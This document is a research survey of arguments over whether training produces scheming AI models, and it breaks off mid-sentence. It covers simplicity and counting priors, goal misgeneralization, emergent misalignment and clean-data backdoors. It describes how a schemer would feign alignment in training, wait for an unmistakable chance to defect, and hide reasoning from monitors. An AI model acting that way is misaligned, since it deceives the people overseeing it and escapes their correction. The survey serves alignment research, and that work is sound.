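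To estimate the first disadvantage alone, the extra reasoning, Carlsmith considered a network that can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If a schemer needs 10 of those steps to decide to play along, and does nothing else during them, it uses about 0.1% of its computation on the decision. Even if a simpler goal saves a million weights, the generous estimate, that is only 0.0001% of the network. Carlsmith concluded that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

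That comparison treats both quantities as shares of the network's resources. Applying the formal priors to the same figures can reverse the result. The last row assumes about one operation per weight, or a trillion in total.

| How training weighs the two | Saving from a goal 50 bits simpler | Cost of the extra reasoning | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| By their effect on performance | 1 in 20 billion weights | 1 in 1,000 steps | aligned model |
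| 2^(-length) | 50 bits | none | schemer |
| 2^(-length)/time | 50 bits | 0.0014 bits | schemer |
| Halving for each operation | about 50 operations | about 1 billion operations | aligned model |

The speed prior in the third row penalizes the logarithm of running time. Running 0.1% longer adds a penalty of log2(1.001) bits, or about 0.0014 bits, so this prior would favour a schemer that was just one bit shorter than the aligned model. Whether a speed prior disfavours schemers therefore depends on how steeply it penalizes computation.

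The estimate of 0.1% is also uncertain. Carlsmith notes that a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its other work, which could add much less running time. It might also store the conclusion "do well in training" in its weights instead of deriving it each time, which would add to the model's length rather than its running time. Gradient descent might then strengthen the stored conclusion and let the original goal disappear, leaving a model that just tries to do well in training.

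Hubinger did not expect developers to use a strong speed bias, because it would make models generalize badly. Hubinger cited double descent as evidence, a pattern in which test error falls as networks get larger, rises to a peak and then falls again. In the language-translation example Hubinger showed, the peak came near the smallest network that could fit the training data perfectly. Hubinger treated that network as the one a speed prior would favor, and inferred from its high test error that real-world patterns are simple rather than quick to compute.

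However, the smallest network also has the fewest weights, so the same curve could count against a preference for few weights, which is one measure of simplicity. One reader also objected that even if the fastest models generalize badly, limited computing power still favors the faster models among those that generalize well.

A milder pressure would be to reward a model for using as little computation as possible on each input, as developers do when they reward short written reasoning. Hubinger thought this could discourage scheming on easy inputs, where scheming adds unnecessary computation. On inputs that require long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to reach a good answer.

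Carlsmith suggested giving models less time and making them plan in text that people can read. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) make the second option look less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The best earlier model in the tests could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Recent models could also leave specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

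Scheming might also make a model worse at its task for reasons unrelated to computation. Carlsmith imagines two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years. One loves the work, and the other is waiting for a payment to spend on paperclips. Carlsmith expects the enthusiast to do better, because someone who cares about a task develops tastes and habits that suit it. But people get tired and bored, so the comparison may not carry over to a neural network.

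### Smooth functions and shallow circuits

Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. One of their reasons is that networks favour smooth functions, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it has left the test environment. If training penalizes such abrupt changes, it should penalize schemers.

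However, the signs don't have to be subtle, because a schemer could wait for an opportunity that nobody could mistake for a test. Its behaviour would then change abruptly only between situations that are already very different. Carlsmith notes that waiting has a drawback for the schemer, which may meanwhile help its developers make later systems safe. Useful behaviour also requires abrupt changes. A model that writes code has to respond to a single wrong character, because that can stop a program from running. A smoothness bias strong enough to rule out schemers might therefore rule out good programmers as well.

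As their other reason, Belrose and Pope argue that scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into short paths through a network. They describe modern deep networks as collections of shallower ones. Information can skip layers in a residual network, so many of the paths through it are short.

Carlsmith estimated that deciding to play along takes 10 steps of reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's results without written steps suggest that current networks can do many more steps internally. A model that reasons in text can also continue over many passes, so the depth of a single pass does not limit it. The objection is stronger against the harder parts of scheming, such as telling traps from real opportunities while also completing a task.

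In a more general reply, a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post grants that most functions cannot plan or deceive, and that a randomly initialized network certainly can't. But the commenter argues that the case for schemers concerns very capable systems, in which training has already overcome any bias against long chains of reasoning. This answers part of the objection, but a model that can carry out a complicated deception may not do so, just as people who can lie usually tell the truth. A bias toward smooth or shallow computation could still affect how often a capable model deceives.

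### Whether models understand their situation

A schemer has to know that it is in training. In 2022, Hubinger thought language models did not know this about themselves, although they already knew many facts about machine learning. He expected them to learn it once knowing it helped them perform better.

Evidence on recent models is mixed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), a post by someone who builds alignment evaluations full time, argues that frontier models are not very aware of being evaluated, and that people sometimes mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness.

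The two claims are compatible. A schemer needs to tell tests from real use reliably, and a model that sometimes reacts to monitoring may not be able to. Even frequent suspicion during tests isn't enough. A model that suspected a test in 95% of tests would learn very little from its suspicion if it also suspected one in 90% of ordinary tasks. If it suspected one in only 1% of ordinary tasks, it could use its suspicion to decide when to behave.

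Better evidence that models understand their training would show that schemers are possible, but not that they are more likely than the alternatives, because all three kinds of model in Hubinger's argument understand their training equally well. Whether a model is a schemer still depends on its goal.

### A newer version of the comparison

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* restates the problem for models trained by reward, asking which motivations lead to behaviour that training reinforces and that therefore influences the deployed model. Three broad kinds of motivation meet this condition equally well. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or whatever else gets a model selected, for its own sake. Schemers pursue it as a means to a later goal. The third kind is a mix of motives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour. Since behaviour in training can't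 distinguish the three, which one results depends on what the post calls implicit priors, including simplicity and speed.

This version weakens the link between simplicity and scheming. Fitness-seekers and schemers both have a single goal that applies in every situation, so a simplicity bias could favour either of them over a patchwork. For the bias to favour schemers in particular, their goal would have to be simpler than the fitness-seekers' goal, and the gain in simplicity would be of the kind Carlsmith estimated.

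A commenter on the post asks whether speed should count as a prior. If slow reasoning matters only because it lowers the reward, it belongs with the other effects of behaviour. The formal speed priors would then be the wrong tool, and the relevant comparison would be the first row of the table, where the aligned model wins.

Even a correct account of what training selects may not be enough to predict a model's goals. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, says that the original post left out how a model's motivations may change when it reflects on them. In Hubinger's formula, the goal is a fixed part of the program. If a model can revise its goal by thinking about it, knowing how many bits it takes to write down the initial goal may not help much in predicting the goal it later acts on.

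## Counting arguments and the choice of what to count

The simplicity argument for schemers compares how many bits different goals take to write down. A related argument, the counting argument, compares how many goals of each kind there are. Carlsmith thinks most other arguments for expecting schemers depend on some version of the counting argument.

### From many goals to a probable schemer

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, meaning one run through a task. To get a high reward, a model that isn't a schemer has to value something fairly specific: gold coins, something that almost always goes together with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could have nearly any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible over all time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to perform well in training.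 In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers perform well in training. The conclusion of what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. It works if training is equally likely to produce any of the models that perform well, but schemers and non-schemers may differ in ways that affect which one gradient descent selects. Even if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes might do better to spread probability evenly over cuisines than over individual restaurants.

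Even a huge imbalance in numbers can be easy to overcome. Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to offset the imbalance, and a large training run may take more than a million. But those steps offset it only if something makes gradient descent favor non-schemers, such as the extra computation that scheming requires.

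Carlsmith relies instead on a vaguer version, the hazy counting argument. A model could apparently become a schemer in many ways and still get a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids all of them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals is a reason to take scheming seriously, but it doesn't give a probability. Carlsmith would not give similar weight to the possibility that a model behaves well because it wants its developers to get raises, since that requires one peculiar goal. Carlsmith calls the hazy version unprincipled, and worries that being around people who already take scheming seriously may be part of its appeal.

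### A parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope replied to both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A network that generalizes has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on new ones) can do almost anything on new inputs, so more possible networks overfit than generalize. By the reasoning of the strict argument, training should therefore produce a network that overfits. Before deep learning, many researchers expected any model with more weights than training examples to overfit.

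Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 10^8 pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function can assign any sum to any pair, so there are 19,999^(10^8) functions, a number with about 430 million digits. Training on 992 pairs fixes the outputs for those pairs and leaves the other 99,999,008 open. A function drawn at random from those that fit the training data would get only about 5,000 of the remaining pairs right, or 0.005%. Roughly 1 in 10^(185,000,000) of these functions would get more than half of the remaining pairs right. Yet networks trained on this task generalize to new sums.

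The counting argument also conflicts with the finding that wider networks usually generalize better. It implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad. Belrose and Pope infer that gradient descent is nothing like drawing uniformly from the functions that fit the training data. Training can still produce the bad functions, since researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data and fail on everything else.

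One reader objected that this evidence is selective. Researchers use gradient descent because it generalizes well, so generalization may be the one property for which counting gives the wrong answer. Belrose replied that this matters only if developers train future systems by some other method. That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because counting could still give the right answer about other properties of networks trained by gradient descent. Developers can test for generalization on held-out examples and discard methods that fail, but they have no equally direct test for scheming.

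Belrose and Pope also wrote a hazy version of the parody, in which there are many ways to overfit, so overfitting deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training avoids it. This is weaker than the strict parody because it does not apply when such an explanation exists. There is now a great deal of evidence that networks usually avoid overfitting, and a plausible explanation of why.

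### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger agreed that counting functions doesn't work, and argued that one should instead count the programs that compute them. There is only one addition function, but a vast number of programs add correctly, including all those that contain unused code. This applies the earlier padding argument to overfitting.

A reader of the post considered a one-megabyte file, which holds 8 million bits. If a lookup table of training answers fills half the file, the other 4 million bits can take any value, so 2^4,000,000 files contain that table. These free bits can produce any behaviour on new inputs, and the parody relies on that freedom. A rule that takes one kilobyte leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 files contain the rule. Its free bits have no effect on behaviour, like comments in a program, but each setting still counts as a separate file. The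 rule is therefore in 2^3,992,000 times as many files as the table, and someone who picks a file at random from those that fit the data should expect it to generalize.

The same reasoning covers the addition task. Storing 992 sums takes about 14,000 bits, so counting programs favours the addition rule as long as the rule is shorter than that, and in an ordinary programming language it is much shorter. Hubinger also argued that larger networks do better because they can run algorithms that need more computation, so speed matters less, and simplicity more, in determining which algorithm the network learns.

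A program could also check whether it is in training, apply the rule if it is, and produce nonsense if it isn't. Most of its bits are free too, but the check uses some of them up. Suppose the 992 training pairs are a random sample, and a program gives wrong answers on an arbitrary half of all pairs. It needs roughly one extra bit per training pair, 992 in total, to ensure that they all fall in the half it answers correctly. Such programs are then rarer than programs that just apply the rule by a factor of about 2^992.

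If a simple feature such as the date separates training from later use, the check might take only 20 bits, which would shrink the factor to about a million. The corrected count is therefore much better evidence about new examples like the training data than about situations a model can easily tell apart from training, which are the situations relevant to scheming.

### Whether the corrected count favours schemers

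Hubinger thinks that counting programs still supports the case for schemers. As in the simplicity argument, the calculation assumes that models share a world model and a search procedure and differ only in their goals. It uses three quantities:

- a, the number of bits that specify the aligned goal;
- l, the number of bits needed to give a model some long-term goal, whatever it is;
- b, the additional bits that determine which long-term goal it is.

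Suppose that a is 50, l is 20 and b is 100. Any particular schemer's goal then takes 120 bits, compared with 50 for the aligned goal. But if the model will scheme whatever the last 100 bits are, only the first 20 have to be right. A random string of bits gives a schemer with probability 2^(-20) and an aligned model with probability 2^(-50), so schemers are 2^30 (about a billion) times as common. If l were 60, aligned models would be about a thousand times as common as schemers. Schemers outnumber aligned models whenever l is smaller than a, even if every individual schemer is more complex than the aligned model.

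Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, made the same point in words, calling counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. The phrase "The goal is" can be completed in many ways, of which "The goal is helpfulness" is only one, and the unfinished phrase is also shorter than the full sentence. If a program stops specifying its goal after "is", whatever bits happen to come next will supply one. Byrnes also thought that an instruction to pick a goal at random was quite simple.

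Another participant asked what counting adds once simplicity determines how much weight each possibility gets. Counting is informative for lottery tickets, which are all equally likely to win, but not for possible explanations if some are far more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its bias is close to 60%, even though almost every possible value for the bias is wrong. The reply was that one can always multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability.

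Both points are correct, and Hubinger's example shows how they fit together. It has 2^100 schemer goals, each with a weight of 2^(-120), so their total weight is 2^(-20). With 2^1,000 goals of 1,020 bits each, the total would be the same. The number of goals cancels against their length, leaving l, the number of bits needed to have a long-term goal at all. The number of goals that could lead to scheming therefore doesn't help estimate l. And l may not be small, because the free bits have to produce something that the model's planner can pursue. Any other requirement on the goal, such as applying in nearly every training episode, also adds to l.

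The comparison also omits models that are neither schemers nor exactly aligned. A commenter noted that a network may represent many quantities that closely track reward, and that a model pursuing any of them would do as well in training as a schemer. Some of these models might be safe in practice, for instance because they care only about the current episode. Hubinger agreed that more realistic assumptions would complicate the analysis, and presented the calculation as the simplest theoretical model in which counting predicts both generalization and scheming.

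The same commenter also applied a counting argument to a setup closer to a real network. In it, a model predicts the consequences of a vast number of possible actions, each as a list of numbers, and scores them with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers. Training adjusts only the probe. If the model can predict the effects of its training well enough, two types of probe earn a high reward. One type almost perfectly tracks whatever training rewards. The other mostly measures long-term outcomes, and it gives high scores to rewarded actions because they keep training from changing the probe. A capable network probably makes many long-term predictions but needs only one prediction of reward. If it had 1,001 independent predictions of equal variance, one of which was reward, a random probe would typically have a correlation of about 0.03 with reward.

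This version at least specifies a quantity researchers could measure, the share of variation in a network's activations that comes from long-term predictions. But it assumes that training selects among probes roughly in proportion to how often they would come up at random, an assumption the commenter called a ballpark guess. It also assumes that the model stores its goal in a separate place and has accurate information about what that goal is.

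### The distribution that training starts from

Belrose saw no reason to expect results about Turing machines to carry over to neural networks. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose took the relevant prior to be the distribution over functions that results from drawing a network's initial weights at random, as developers do. For very wide networks, a neural network Gaussian process describes this distribution. Belrose expected it to favour functions that vary slowly, which would count against schemers.

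The two sides disagreed less about this than their tone suggests. Hubinger also liked counting over this distribution, but thought it would be hard to derive a claim about deception from a claim about weights. A Gaussian process gives the probability that a random network's outputs on a set of inputs take certain values. Nobody knows how to tell from those values whether a capable network would scheme.

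Critics also doubted that the original argument had ever counted weight settings. In the 2022 talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially only one internally aligned model. That can't be true of weight settings, because many different settings compute the same function. For example, reordering the 100 neurons in a single hidden layer gives 100! (about 10^158) settings that behave identically. Hubinger replied that the talk was a simplified presentation. A count over weights would have to include all these copies, and there is no reason to assume that aligned models and schemers have the same number of them.

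The dispute is partly about what "counting argument" means. Belrose does not consider a calculation that uses the real initialization distribution to be a counting argument, because it doesn't treat any set of possibilities as equally likely by default. Hubinger replied that the Solomonoff prior does start from equal chances, since each bit of the random program is as likely to be 0 as 1. Belrose answered that the resulting prior gives exponentially more weight to short programs, and that this is a substantial assumption about the world however it is derived.

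### Indifference and Bertrand's chord

Belrose and Pope trace the error in the counting arguments to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle works for the faces of a die only because people design dice to land on each face equally often. It also implies that dice will often balance on a corner, if we apply it to the angle at which a die comes to rest, and that every event has a 50% chance, if we apply it to the options "it happens" and "it doesn't".

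Carlsmith asked what would replace the principle of indifference. Someone who wakes up in one of a thousand identical white rooms will think the chance of being in room 734 is about one in a thousand, although no random process put them there. If a substitute explains that judgement, one would need to know why it doesn't also give schemers substantial probability.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle only to whatever explains the rest. If a model's goal explains its behaviour, one could then spread probability evenly over goals but not over behaviours, and the parody would no longer match the original argument. Belrose and Pope reject this proposal. They also deny that goals are fundamental in this way, because they regard a goal as a summary of behaviour. On their view, a frog that snaps at flies does not differ in any way that matters from one that snaps at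 small black dots, if every small black dot they meet is a fly. A list of possible goals is therefore not a list of distinct things to count. However, even if goals are only summaries, a schemer and an aligned model might behave very differently in situations that do arise, so one can still ask which of them training produces.

In May 2026, participants in an online discussion of counting arguments considered Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem for the principle of indifference. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is longer than the triangle's sides. There are at least three natural ways to calculate it.

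| What has an equal chance of being anywhere | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The chord's two ends, on the circle | The second end falls on the third of the circle opposite the first | 1/3 |
| The point where the chord crosses a radius at right angles | That point is in the half of the radius nearer the centre | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, inside the circle | The midpoint falls within an inner circle of half the radius | 1/4 |

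All three methods treat some quantity as uniformly distributed, and nothing in the question favours any one of them. A "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it. The participant who raised the paradox argued that the same is true of minds. Counting goals reduces a very complicated object to a single feature, which can distort proportions, just as the Mercator projection makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa.

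In the addition task, success on new sums is practically impossible if all functions are weighted equally, but almost certain if all programs are. By comparison, the answers to Bertrand's problem differ by at most a factor of two.

Gyges makes a related objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*, using a comparison to creationism. Evolution modifies proteins that already work, and the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% alike. Creationists overlook this when they argue, as they sometimes do, that working proteins are too rare among all possible sequences for evolution to have found them. Gyges argues that developers similarly start from human data and existing models, so the share of dangerous minds among all possible minds has little to do with what they will build. This is a good objection to treating an AI system as a random draw from all possible minds, but it is weaker against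 Hubinger, who starts with models that already behave perfectly in training and asks how they differ elsewhere.

The main reply in the May discussion was that the choice of measure, meaning the rule for how much each set of possibilities counts, makes little difference to the conclusion, because friendly goals have a tiny share on almost any reasonable measure. The participant who made this reply imagined assigning random values to the weights of an enormous transformer. Some settings would produce a superintelligent system, and a very small fraction of those systems would be friendly. Making friendliness likely would require building a lot of specific information about human values into the distribution. This is a reasonable response to Bertrand's paradox, since a conclusion that holds on every plausible measure doesn't depend on choosing between them. In the chord problem, for example,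 one can still say that the probability is between 1/4 and 1/2.

The first participant called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps very few would give it legs, but evolution produced legs repeatedly because it selected for them. Training likewise adds a lot of specific information, so a set of measures that leaves training out may not include anything close to the real distribution. The two sides disagree about whether this information is enough to make a system friendly.

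The defender and the critic of counting arguments ended closer together than they began. The defender gave illustrative odds, starting at around 1 in 10^9,999 for a random superintelligent network and rising to perhaps 50% after all the usual stages of training. On these figures, almost everything depends on training rather than the initial count. The critic accepted that counts provide some evidence, but less of it the further they are from how developers actually train systems.

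Belrose and Pope have shown that an unweighted count of functions or goals is no basis for predicting what training produces, and Hubinger accepts this for functions. Hubinger and Byrnes have shown that a count can predict good generalization and still favour schemers, so good generalization is not by itself evidence against scheming. But nobody has measured l or a in a real network, so the corrected count doesn't provide a probability either. Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at 0.1% or less, but the failure of the counting argument alone can't support that estimate. As Carlsmith pointed out in reply, it would take positive evidence that gradient descent disfavours schemers.

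## Misgeneralization: what a simplicity bias predicts outside the training data

Nobody can yet check directly whether training favours schemers, but researchers can build smaller cases with the same structure. They choose training data that fits both the intended rule and a proxy, a different rule that gives the same answers on that data. If training favours simple solutions, the network should learn the simpler rule and keep following it on new inputs, where the two rules give different answers. Misgeneralization happens when the network still behaves competently on those inputs but follows the proxy.

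A test needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the outcome, or it will be circular in the same way as Carlsmith's trivial simplicity. "Go right" and "get coins" are equally short in English, and neither their length nor intuition reliably shows which is simpler for a network that receives only pixels.

### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play it from the pixels on the screen, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too varied for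 it to succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent often ran straight past the coin, and its small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

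Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising the percentage reduced it further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

In one maze game, the reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers instead trained agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A trade-off between a rule's length and its fit to the training data could explain this, since heading for the corner still brings an agent close to the cheese when the region is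 small.

These results don't show that the proxies were simpler, because Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the complexity of either rule. They wrote that moving right appeared to be easier to learn, and suggested two general reasons why a proxy might be. It may use features that are simpler or that the network's inductive biases favour, or it may give the agent more frequent feedback than the intended goal does. The second reason doesn't involve description length, and it may explain what happened in a third game, where agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Agents trained where keys were scarce went out of their way to collect every key when keys were plentiful, although half of them were useless.

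One of the experiments can be compared with an independent measure of simplicity. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. This is consistent with Scimeca and colleagues' finding that their networks needed far fewer weights to learn colour than shape, although they used different images and networks.

CoinRun also raises a problem for arguments that treat a model's goal as a single object. The agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the actor's training. The critic assigned its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the spot the critic valued most. The two parts had learned different proxies from the same experience. Hubinger's comparison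 of schemers and aligned models has one term for the length of the goal, and it is unclear which proxy's length that term should measure.

### Whether wrong generalizations are too numerous

In one form of the counting argument, developers won't get the behaviour they train for because too many other rules fit the training data. If that is right, moving the coin in 2% of the levels (2,000 of 100,000) should hardly have helped, because an astronomical number of rules send the agent to the coin in those levels but not in all new ones.

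A simplicity prior explains why the agent learned none of them. As in the addition task, a rule that fails on an arbitrary half of all possible levels needs about one extra bit for each level it has to get right, or 2,000 bits in total.

The result is weaker evidence about situations that developers cannot sample, because the test levels were no longer a new kind of level once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The replication with coins in the rightmost 20% is more informative, since most of the test positions were outside the agent's training range.

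CoinRun therefore counts against the claim that wrong generalizations are too numerous to exclude, but it also shows that training can favor a single wrong rule over the intended one until the data contradicts it. Moving the coin during training worked because the researchers knew which feature to vary. For a schemer, the equivalent would be a training episode in which misbehaving looked safe to the model but wasn't.

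### Shortcuts and how to measure them

Earlier examples of proxies, called shortcuts, came from image classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes networks that detected grass instead of cows, or a metal token instead of pneumonia. The paper compares these networks to speakers who minimize effort by saying "plane" for "airplane". How easy a word is to say depends on its length and on the speaker's anatomy and previous experience with language. By analogy, what is easy for a network to learn depends on its architecture and training data.

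*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates a feature's predictivity, how well it predicts the label, from its availability, how easily the network can use it. In earlier work it cites, networks given two equally predictive image features usually relied on the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from their activations before training. *MultiContrievers* (2024) describes a related measure, the number of bits needed to encode the labels using a probe trained on growing amounts of data. Features that need few bits tend to become shortcuts. Both measures can predict an outcome, but they measure how easily a particular network can extract a feature, which may have little to do with the length of the shortest program that computes it.

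Scimeca and colleagues' count of weights also matched networks' preferences when colour was removed as a cue. The networks then relied mainly on size, the next simplest cue by that count. The experiment with displaced weights ordered the cues slightly differently. Networks that used shape withstood larger displacements than networks that used size, although networks given both cues preferred size.

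Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, built features of chosen complexity. Each feature was a string of bits, and its value depended on whether a hidden half of them contained an odd number of 1s. Longer strings were harder to learn. In one experiment, five weak features each matched the label 60% of the time and one strong feature always matched it. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer and a plain feedforward network both fitted the training data almost perfectly. But they struggled to use the strong feature once it was 10 bits long, or 14 bits when the weak features had only 2 bits each.

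This is what a simplicity bias predicts, but longer features hurt the transformer more, while noisier features hurt the feedforward network more. Paren's networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not be the only cause. Even with a perfect measure of a feature's length, we could not predict which feature a network uses without knowing how that network trades length against reliability.

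### Predicting when a network will switch

Marty and colleagues' compression theory is more precise because it predicts how much data a network needs before it switches from one feature to another. To score a feature, they shuffle all the others so that only that one predicts the label. They then train new networks on larger and larger samples and use each network to predict the next block of labels. The score is the number of extra bits needed to encode the labels with these predictions instead of the final network's.

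For example, suppose the first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 900 take 0.3 bits each, and the final network takes 0.1 bits per label. The feature's description length is the total excess over that final rate, which is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.2 = 270 bits. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

The researchers tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into low and high numbers. In one set of experiments, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape, so more data should make networks switch from colour to shape. In another set, each image carried a watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, but a network could use it only by memorizing many arbitrary patterns. More data should eventually make this network less robust, because it relies on the watermarks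 instead of the digit, and the watermarks may not correspond to the same labels elsewhere.

Both switches happened, and the predicted and observed amounts of data correlated at 0.976 across the experiments. Making colour noisier brought the first switch forward, while adding watermark patterns delayed the second. The networks switched gradually, though under the theory they would drop one feature entirely and adopt the next. Marty and colleagues caution that realistic tasks have many partly predictive features that are hard to separate.

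This is a genuine test because the scores came from separate training runs on one feature at a time. But the measure depends on the kind of network. A short program can compute a cryptographic hash, yet the hash would get an enormous score because ordinary networks can't learn it from examples. The theory also leaves out how much compute training takes. In Paren's experiments, a transformer trained for a fixed number of steps reached 75.7% accuracy on an 18-bit feature from 8,000 examples, but only 50.1%, about chance, from 80,000. With ten times as many steps on the larger data set, it reached 100%.

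### Narrow and general solutions in fine-tuning

Language models add a complication, because developers usually fine-tune a model that has already learned a great deal. Fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Narrow harmless data can also change a model's behavior broadly. According to *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, models fine-tuned on a small list of 19th-century bird names act as if they were living in the 19th century even in contexts unrelated to birds.

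The medical data fits at least two rules: "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers to everything". A simplicity argument can favour the second, since the first needs an extra condition limiting it to medicine. But researchers found the effect by accident and offered such explanations afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that training favours the general solution. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a search for the narrow solution using 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and data set. None produced better behaviour on other topics with an equal or lower training loss.

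Narrow solutions also exist, and developers can reach them by limiting which weights change. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning updates every layer, the amount of unsafe behaviour in the training domain largely determines the amount in another domain. Updating only the last three layers could preserve the trained behaviour without spreading it. When every layer is updated, the relationship between domains hardly changed with the model's family or size, or with the strength of regularization (usually a penalty such as weight decay). If an explicit penalty on weights caused training to favour the general solution, changing the penalty should have changed the relationship. Gradient descent may still favour small changes to the weights without any explicit penalty.

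Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a possible reason for the spread in one 14-billion-weight model. Before fine-tuning, the model's activations already contained a set of directions associated with a misaligned persona. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would have learned the narrow rule if the general one had been unavailable.

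Some of these findings may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly.

### Clean data that creates a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean training data can strengthen a backdoor, although one would expect it to weaken the backdoor or have no effect.

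Their simplest case is a small digit classifier. They fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the false label 7, plus correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network could fit this data by calling every 0 to 4 a 7 and ignoring the patch. When the researchers added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called only 9.8% of them 7. They then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Now only the patch distinguished the images falsely labelled 7 from the other images of 0 to 4, and the network called 60.5% of the patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s 7. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the rate fell from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the amount of data did not cause the increase.

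In the language model experiments, a model instructed to answer in German first continued 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, without writing any German words. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and answered everyone else in English.

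Developers sometimes try to contain bad behaviour by explicitly asking for it in the training prompt, hoping the model won't show it otherwise. In a third experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating with such a prompt. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When they replaced 80% of the examples with ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed at 4.5%. Someone who tested only the cheating examples could have concluded that they were nearly harmless.

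Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits data while penalizing the squares of its coefficients. In the German example, the model can attribute the hidden trait to the task of continuing lists or to the name Michael. The fraction of the trait that appears when Michael asks an ordinary question is

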